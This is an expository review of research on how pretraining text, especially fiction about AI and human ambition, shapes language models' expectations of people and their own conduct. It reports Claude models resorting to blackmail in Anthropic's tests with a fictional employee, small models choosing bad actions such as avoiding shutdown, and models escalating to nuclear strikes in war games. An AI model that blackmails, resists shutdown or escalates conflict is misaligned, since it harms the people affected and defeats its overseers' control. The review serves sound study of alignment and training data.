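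Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what its pretraining led it to expect of an AI in that position. They think it "most likely" got those expectations from science fiction. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, so it offered little guidance on what to do when given an email account and a secret. This is close to the danger described earlier, that a workplace prompt might accidentally read like a thriller.

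The evidence for this explanation is indirect but fairly good. In a similar test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. Stories about admirable AIs also helped reduce blackmail, although they weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues trained text predictors on these stories and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave). After a little ordinary chat training, the models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

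A separate comparison measured the stories' contribution. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts as it stayed calm in difficult conversations, set boundaries and avoided being too hard on itself. This is about the closest anyone has come to training a model on contented characters. Kutasov and colleagues think the emphasis on psychological health was important, but they accept that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have been enough.

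The improvement also doesn't prove that science fiction caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't prove that a lack of aspirin caused it. To test the cause, researchers would have to pretrain a model without stories about dangerous AIs and see whether the blackmail went away.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes close to that test with much smaller models. The researchers trained several versions from scratch and asked each to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown, in about 4,000 situations. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action when told they were AI assistants. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text and covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

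| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models behave worse, and a modest number of good examples more than offsets this. The difference persisted after post-training, when the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. Oddly, the model given extra documents about bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after the same post-training. This may be the effect that Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts, where bad examples made a fault easier to correct.

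The removed text included research papers and news as well as science fiction, so the result isn't specifically about stories. In a further comparison, the researchers rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a good AI, such as a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. These novels helped far less than short documents about what an AI does in a dangerous situation. The researchers suggest that too much of the novels' text was plot and scenery, and that lessons from everyday adventures may not transfer to high-stakes choices in such small models. Kutasov and colleagues' stories focused more on the AI's own decisions, which may be why they worked better.

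### From AI characters to human ones

These experiments show that expectations from pretraining can shape a model's behavior in situations that post-training didn't cover, which makes it more plausible that human characters from fiction affect an assistant. The process doesn't seem to require the character to be a machine, so a model asked to run a company could fall back on what it has read about chief executives.

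A story about an AI describes how AIs behave, and a model can identify itself as an AI, so the story applies to it in a way that a biography of Napoleon does not. The difference between Claude and other names suggests that such labels matter, though *Story Imprinting* found no clear advantage for AI characters.

Human ambition could also reach the Assistant secondhand, because authors tend to base their artificial beings on people. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* learns about people largely from a few books he finds in a wood, including Plutarch's *Lives* and Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Plutarch's book does him good, since he comes away admiring the peaceful lawgivers more than the warriors, but he sees his own situation in that of Milton's Satan. A model trained on the many later stories influenced by *Frankenstein* may learn to expect an AI to have a rebel's pride and resentment,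 which Milton gave to Satan long before anyone wrote about computers.

This route would be easier to block than the direct one. Marks and colleagues recommend adding more good AI characters to training data, and the results from Anthropic and *Alignment Pretraining* suggest this can work without removing any existing text. The characters added so far have mostly been honest and willing to accept being switched off. To counter the exaggerated drive a model may have learned from human heroes, developers could also add AI characters that do a job adequately, say it is finished, and leave it alone.

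## What models assume about people, and what they write and do in human roles

In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", a simple example of reporting bias. A model that estimated banana colors from these counts would classify most bananas as green, much as a model might classify most people as driven based on novels and histories. Color is easier to test than ambition because people can see it directly.

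### Colors and nannies

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colors, then compared the answers with predictions from small language models such as GPT-2. The predictions matched the skewed counts in text more closely than the workers' answers did. For objects with one typical color, such as carrots, the best model ranked the right color first 43% of the time. Choosing the color that books mention most often with the object was right 44% of the time.

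A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on much larger models. With five solved examples in the prompt, the smallest version of GPT-3 got 20% of the single-color objects right and the largest got 82%. As the models grew, their answers came closer to human judgments and stopped getting closer to the word counts. The largest models had apparently learned the usual colors of things from text that mostly mentions exceptions.

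The wording of the question, which began "It is known that most bananas have the color", may have helped. Liu and colleagues point out that writers may rarely use "most" when they describe an unusual banana. A model can therefore learn that "most" signals the ordinary case. This fits the earlier suggestion that writing contains clues that correct its own bias. But a model gets this clue only when somebody asks what is typical, which nobody does when it is running a company's email.

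An extremely ambitious clerk is unlikely but possible, and in one study language models were worse at recognizing unlikely events than impossible ones. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave five models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence in each pair the model rated as more probable. When one event was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models chose the possible one 96% of the time on average. When both events were possible but one was less likely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they chose the likelier one 78% of the time. Human ratings favored the likelier event in 95% of these pairs.

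These models were trained only to predict words, so the gap shows what they did not learn from prediction alone. The gap narrowed steadily as models grew, and the largest one tested, with 30 billion parameters, reached 84%. These results are out of date, since current models are far larger and would very likely do better on both tests. More recent work mostly compares models' expectations with what people do in surveys and games, which is closer to the objection about ambition.

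### How generous models expect people to be

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. The game suits this question because the giver has nothing to gain by being generous. For *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023) collected the instructions from 108 such experiments in twelve countries. They gave each set to GPT-4 and asked how 1,000 people in the experiment's country would choose.

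| Standard dictator games | GPT-4's prediction | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given away | 42.4% | 30.6% |
| People who kept everything | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| People who gave exactly half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| People who gave everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 overestimated generosity in 74 of the 94 standard experiments. In versions where the player could also take money from the stranger, people on average took some, while GPT-4 predicted that they would give. In another version, players could either keep everything or hand it all over, and the researchers varied only the verb. When the generous choice was described as "boosting" the other person, 5% of people chose it, while GPT-4 predicted 37%. The errors were similar for experiments published before GPT-4's training data ended, even though that data could have included their results. *A publicly available benchmark for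 assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) reports the same "optimistic bias" in GPT-4o.

A reader of *Macbeth* might expect a model to learn the reverse. GPT-4 did exaggerate one kind of extreme person, since it predicted two and a half times too many people who give away everything. Novels could be responsible, because they include extremely generous characters such as Jean Valjean as well as obsessive ones such as Captain Ahab, and the ratings of Victorian characters suggested that those novelists overrated kindness. Capraro and colleagues offer two other explanations: the training text may present a rosy picture of people in general, or developers may have caused the error in post-training by rewarding answers that sound agreeable. They did not test a text predictor, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

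A newer experiment, *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also found models too trusting, though in a different way. It used records of 42 people at a Chinese university who each played six rounds with each of five AI agents. The two players could chat before every round, and then each chose to cooperate or defect. Each got two points if both cooperated, but if only one defected, the defector got three and the other got none. Eight models then predicted what the people had done.

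Given the full record of earlier choices and conversations, the models were about right on average. They still put too much faith in promises. When players announced a choice that they had not yet made in that game, which was usually a promise to cooperate, they kept their word 40% of the time. The models gave a 69% chance that they would. Without the conversation, the models had put the chance of that choice at only 13%, so they went from too little confidence to too much on the strength of a sentence. A model that had learned about people mainly from schemers would surely have been more suspicious. (The accurate average says little about what these models would assume of a stranger, because they had already seen how the players behaved.)

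### How calculating they expect people to be

The errors about reasoning are more worrying for the optimist. Suppose that someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth

0.6 × $10 = $6

on average, so a person who maximizes expected winnings always takes it, while plenty of real people take the $5. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked several models to predict people's answers to thousands of problems like this. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the higher expected value. The correlation for people's actual choices was 0.48.

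GPT-4o was in effect predicting that ordinary people maximize their gains, at least when small sums of money are involved. But its predictions may not reflect a stable assumption about people. Without step-by-step reasoning, they correlated with the rule at only 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When a model does reason step by step, it may work out the better option and then report it as what people would choose. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and those predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people were.

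They suggest that editing partly explains this, because authors and editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning before publication. That skew would be unrelated to drama and would also appear in a corpus of cookbooks and tax guides. The models may also have learned from human writing what people assume about each other, which can be wrong. Psychologists have found that people often choose irrationally but still interpret other people's choices as rational. When GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those made by humans.

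A guessing game gave a similar result. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they all choose 33, the best guess is 22, and players who carry the reasoning all the way choose 0. Real people seldom take the reasoning far. In the first experiments nobody chose 0, and only 6% picked a number below 10. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues found that four of five models available in 2024 chose lower numbers than people do, because they expected more sophisticated opponents. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost by playing "too smart".

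These errors do not all go in the same direction. Alekseenko and colleagues mention another game, about requesting money, in which models reasoned less deeply than people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave two OpenAI models the age, sex, education and income of people who had chosen between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than the people had shown. A conqueror is usually bold, so predicting too much caution doesn't make the average person look like one. Neither does assuming that people always pick the higher expected value, because someone who does that is neither cautious nor bold.

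The objection is more about a few extreme people than about the average, and finished models seem to make people too alike. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) had models answer a survey of values as a "typical person". The answers fell among those of Catholic Europe and varied far less than real answers. Asking for people from particular countries helped only partly. Such a model would leave out most obsessives and most hermits. Asking for a typical person can be expected to reduce variation somewhat, but *Words or Deeds?* found something similar without doing so. People cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agreeable agent and 55% with an extraverted one, while the models predicted 64.5% and 63%.

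### Whether the picture affects conduct

The objection holds only if a model acts on its picture of people. *Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to testing this. The researchers trained models to be either prosocial or antisocial, using descriptions of AI users, and then had them play a trust game. One player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player may send some back. A player who expects a fair partner should therefore send more.

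With no record of the partner's past behavior, the prosocial models expected more money back than the antisocial ones did. They expected more from AI users, from people in general and from other AI agents, and they also sent more. So a modest amount of text about one group can change what a model expects of everybody, and its behavior can change in the same direction. The objection depends on a similar link, but one involving ambition rather than trust.

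The link was weak, however. Even the antisocial models sent more than the original model, despite giving less trusting answers to a questionnaire. Another model, OLMo, sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training, but it predicted a slightly smaller return after the prosocial training ($12.60 against $13.20). Its greater generosity therefore seems to have come from something other than a more optimistic view of people.

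Models can also copy a human failing from a description of it. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models showed loss aversion even when the prompt called it a bias. When the prompt contained a detailed scientific report, the size of the bias in the report predicted the size of the bias in the model's choices. This resembles the earlier result with insecure code marked "do not use". A history that calls Napoleon's ambition excessive could likewise lead a model to copy that ambition, although the model would have seen the history during pretraining, not just before making a choice.

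When finished models play economic games as themselves, they mostly look generous and unambitious. According to *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all gave away more than people do in the dictator game. The models differed more in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some models came close to the rational, self-interested offer, some behaved like people, and some offered more than half. Size may also matter, since Bini and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models had preferences more like people's, while their beliefs were often more rational.

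Questionnaires give the same impression. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that on Schwartz's value scales models tend to favor benevolence, universalism, conformity and security over power and achievement. People also rank power last, but they rank achievement in the middle, so the models describe themselves as less ambitious than people do. The review warns that models, like people, tend to give socially desirable answers, and that models' answers may not match their behavior.

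This mildness can disappear when a model plays a character. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) had older chatbots play the trust game as either a selfish or an unselfish person, and compared them with real people of each sort. In a single round, selfish people returned 18% of the money they received. Claude returned nothing when playing a selfish person and GPT-4 returned 7%, though Google's Bard, at 17%, was close to the human figure. Unselfish people returned 20%, while the three chatbots playing them returned between 37% and 50%. Selfish and unselfish people behaved almost alike, but most of the chatbots exaggerated the difference. Characters in fiction differ in much the same way, since authors rarely have a miser act generously. The exaggeration was weaker over repeated rounds, where some of the unselfish chatbots returned less than unselfish people. Still,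 the result suggests that a model asked to act as "an ambitious executive" could play someone more ambitious than most executives.

### Stories about small towns

Exaggerated ambition was scarce in one study of model-written fiction, where it ought to be easiest to find. In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, fifty for each of 236 countries. Nearly all had the same plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event. Romance was almost absent, and the stories smoothed over real conflicts.

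These heroes are much less ambitious than Ahab. They want something, as the theory of plot requires, but a successful festival satisfies them. If anything, a reader who knew people only through these stories would underestimate how much people want to leave home. The prompt probably contributed, since it asked for a story of a given nationality, and asking for a "Norwegian story" encourages details like folk costumes. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model, so other models may write more varied stories.

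The stories do show that a model need not write about subjects in proportion to how often they appear in its training data. Adultery and war are common in published fiction, but GPT-4o-mini produced almost none of either unless asked. The text predictor behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 did produce the ambitious ending in the earlier story of Linda and David, but that is a single sample from a different model.

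### Villains who shout

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well language models play bad characters. They took scenes from novels and sorted the characters into four groups: moral paragons, good people with flaws, egoists and villains. Eighteen leading models of 2025 each played 200 characters from every group. An AI judge deducted points for each lapse in the portrayal, with larger deductions for more severe lapses.

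The average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed but good people and egoists, and malice lowered scores only slightly further. Hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were among the traits that models portrayed worst in villains.

In one scene, Queen Maeve tries to get into the tower of a rival king, Erawan. In the novel, she changes shape to try to seduce him. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she calls him an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that scored highest on villains, wrote a wary exchange in which neither revealed much. Models generally did well with openly brutal villains, and Begbie, the violent drunk in *Trainspotting*, was one of the easiest.

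The results for ambition are less clear than Yi and colleagues suggest. They write that models cope better with villains who have straightforward motives such as arrogance or ambition. Yet in their own figures, ambitious villains drew an average penalty of 3.51, higher than manipulative ones at 3.39 or cruel ones at 3.33. An AI had assigned the traits, and it described about half of the egoists and villains as ambitious, compared with about a sixth of the better characters. That matches the pattern in Victorian novels. (It also described Jean Valjean as ambitious, so the label covers a lot.)

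The researchers attribute the models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training. This is plausible, because the Claude models, which have a reputation for careful safety training, ranked lower on villains than on general chat. But scheming may also be harder to write than anger, because a schemer has to keep a plan hidden for several turns and remember what the other person knows. If that were the only difficulty, giving the models time to reason should have raised their villain scores, but it lowered them slightly. The study didn't include models trained only to predict text, which would have been the obvious way to test the safety-training explanation.

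A model that plays villains badly may still be able to scheme. In Anthropic's tests with the fictional employee Kyle, Claude models resorted to blackmail even though nobody had asked them to play a villain. Researchers studying the toxic persona feature also brought out a power-hungry character in GPT-4o by changing its internal state directly.

### Before and after post-training

Most of these results come from finished models, and most of them point toward mildness. They can't settle whether pretraining gives models an exaggerated picture of ambition, because post-training could more than reverse any exaggeration. The finished model would then look milder than real people, as it would if pretraining had exaggerated nothing. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare the text predictor with the finished model.

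Few have done this. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* cites work by Sorensen and colleagues showing that standard training in values reduces the variety of views in models' output. Post-training therefore probably causes some of the sameness in simulated survey answers, and a text predictor might include more obsessives among the people it simulates. In the coin toss described earlier, post-training changed a prediction about a user's message. Neither comparison is about ambition. The best evidence of how far a text predictor will go in pursuit of a goal comes from a war game.

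### Two war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models govern eight invented countries. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight countries and another described the consequences of their actions. On each of fourteen turns, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or no crisis.

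All five models escalated to some degree, even from the quiet start. They tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A peaceful gesture took 2 points off a country's escalation score, while a nuclear strike added 60. This weighting is reasonable for a study of danger, but a high score doesn't mean that most of a country's actions were warlike.

The five models included GPT-4 before and after post-training. GPT-4-Base, which was trained only to predict text, was the most violent and erratic of the five, while the post-trained GPT-4 was among the calmer ones. GPT-4-Base justified one nuclear attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it", and in another run gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning.

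We would expect this result if post-training hides a tendency toward conflict learned in pretraining. We would also expect it if GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to follow instructions, had not recognized that its task was to govern a country. The *Star Wars* reply may be the most telling detail for the claim about skewed text, because it suggests that the model read a document about rival powers as the start of a film and continued it as fiction.

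Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a richer game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model reflected on the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

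At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear war was rare. The ladder included eight ways of giving ground, from a small concession to surrender. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose any of these eight options. A satisficer would have taken one eventually.

### Why the models escalated

Rivera and colleagues suggest a form of reporting bias as the cause, though they don't use that term. They say scholars of international relations write mostly about how countries escalate and much less about how they calm down, so a model trained on this work may learn that escalation is what countries do. They add that this explanation would need to be tested.

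The idea has some merit, since disputes that diplomats settle quickly rarely get books written about them. But scholars also study restraint. The Cuban crisis of 1962, probably the most studied nuclear crisis, ended with both sides withdrawing missiles. Scholars have also written at length about the "nuclear taboo", because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A model that had learned this record accurately would put the chance of a nuclear strike close to zero. If text explains what happened in 20 of Payne's 21 games, the likelier sources are thrillers, films and planners' scenarios in which nuclear weapons are used.

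The rules of the games explain much of the models' behavior without reference to their training text. In Payne's games with no fixed end, GPT-5.2 was restrained and never won. When the game had a deadline, it turned aggressive and won 75% of the time, though its training text was the same. A deadline changes a player's reasoning because nobody can retaliate after the last turn, and a player who is losing has no later chance to recover. In most of the games, Payne's rules produced accidents that made an action more severe than the model had chosen. A player also gets no credit for a sensible retreat in a game that declares a winner.

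A game about prices makes a useful comparison. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of research on models in strategic games, includes a study in which models ran competing firms. They kept prices above the level that competition should produce, which means that they avoided a price war with no agreement to do so. Avoiding a price war is profitable, while backing down in Payne's game means losing. In both cases the models did what the game rewarded, and a general hunger for conquest would explain only one of them. (Someone who wanted to defend the role of text could reply that price wars make dull novels.)

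People, however, have often played war games without using nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly (2018) examined American games from the Cold War and found that the officials and officers who played were reluctant to use them. The comparison is loose because those games had different rules and the players had colleagues watching. But it does suggest that people don't choose a nuclear strike just because it is on a list of options.

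Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, giving the same crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to models that simulated such teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and with how the researchers set up the discussion. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome, which counts somewhat against the theory that models escalate because they have learned to play ruthless characters. The simulated discussions also showed what the researchers call "farcical harmony": the team members were as agreeable as the people in GPT-4o-mini's small towns, but could still choose harsher measures than the experts did.

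The setting described in the prompt also affects how models behave. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* had GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players would meet only once, which is normally a reason to betray. When the prompt described the game as a matter between friends, GPT-4 cooperated, on the grounds that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. A setting full of missiles and ultimatums could plausibly make a model less cooperative.

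Skewed text could still influence models through this effect of the setting. A prompt about a nuclear standoff resembles a thriller far more than it resembles a foreign ministry's files, most of which are secret or boring. The game's rules reward boldness, and the stories most like the prompt contain examples of it. On present evidence, the rules probably explain much of the difference between games, while the setting and the stories behind it may help explain why models go further than people under similar rules. Scholars' choice of subjects seems the weakest of the proposed causes, and nobody has tested it directly.

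A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the rules or the setting makes the models escalate. Researchers could keep the payoffs, deadlines and accidents of Payne's game but rewrite it as a dispute between two supermarket chains, with a ruinous price cut in place of a nuclear strike. If the models escalated just as fast, the rules would be responsible, and if they started to compromise, the setting would be.

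Ambition itself would be easier to measure in a contest with no violence at all. In a Tullock contest, two players each spend money to compete for a prize *V*, and a player's chance of winning is that player's share of the total spending. Someone who spends *x* against a rival's *y* can expect to gain

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*,

and if both players reason perfectly, each spends *V*/4. For a prize of $20 that is $5. In laboratory experiments, people usually spend a good deal more, apparently because they enjoy winning for its own sake. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, no published study has compared models with people in this game. A model that had learned about people from conquerors should predict that they will spend even more than they do, and if it also acted on that picture, it should overspend when it plays for itself.
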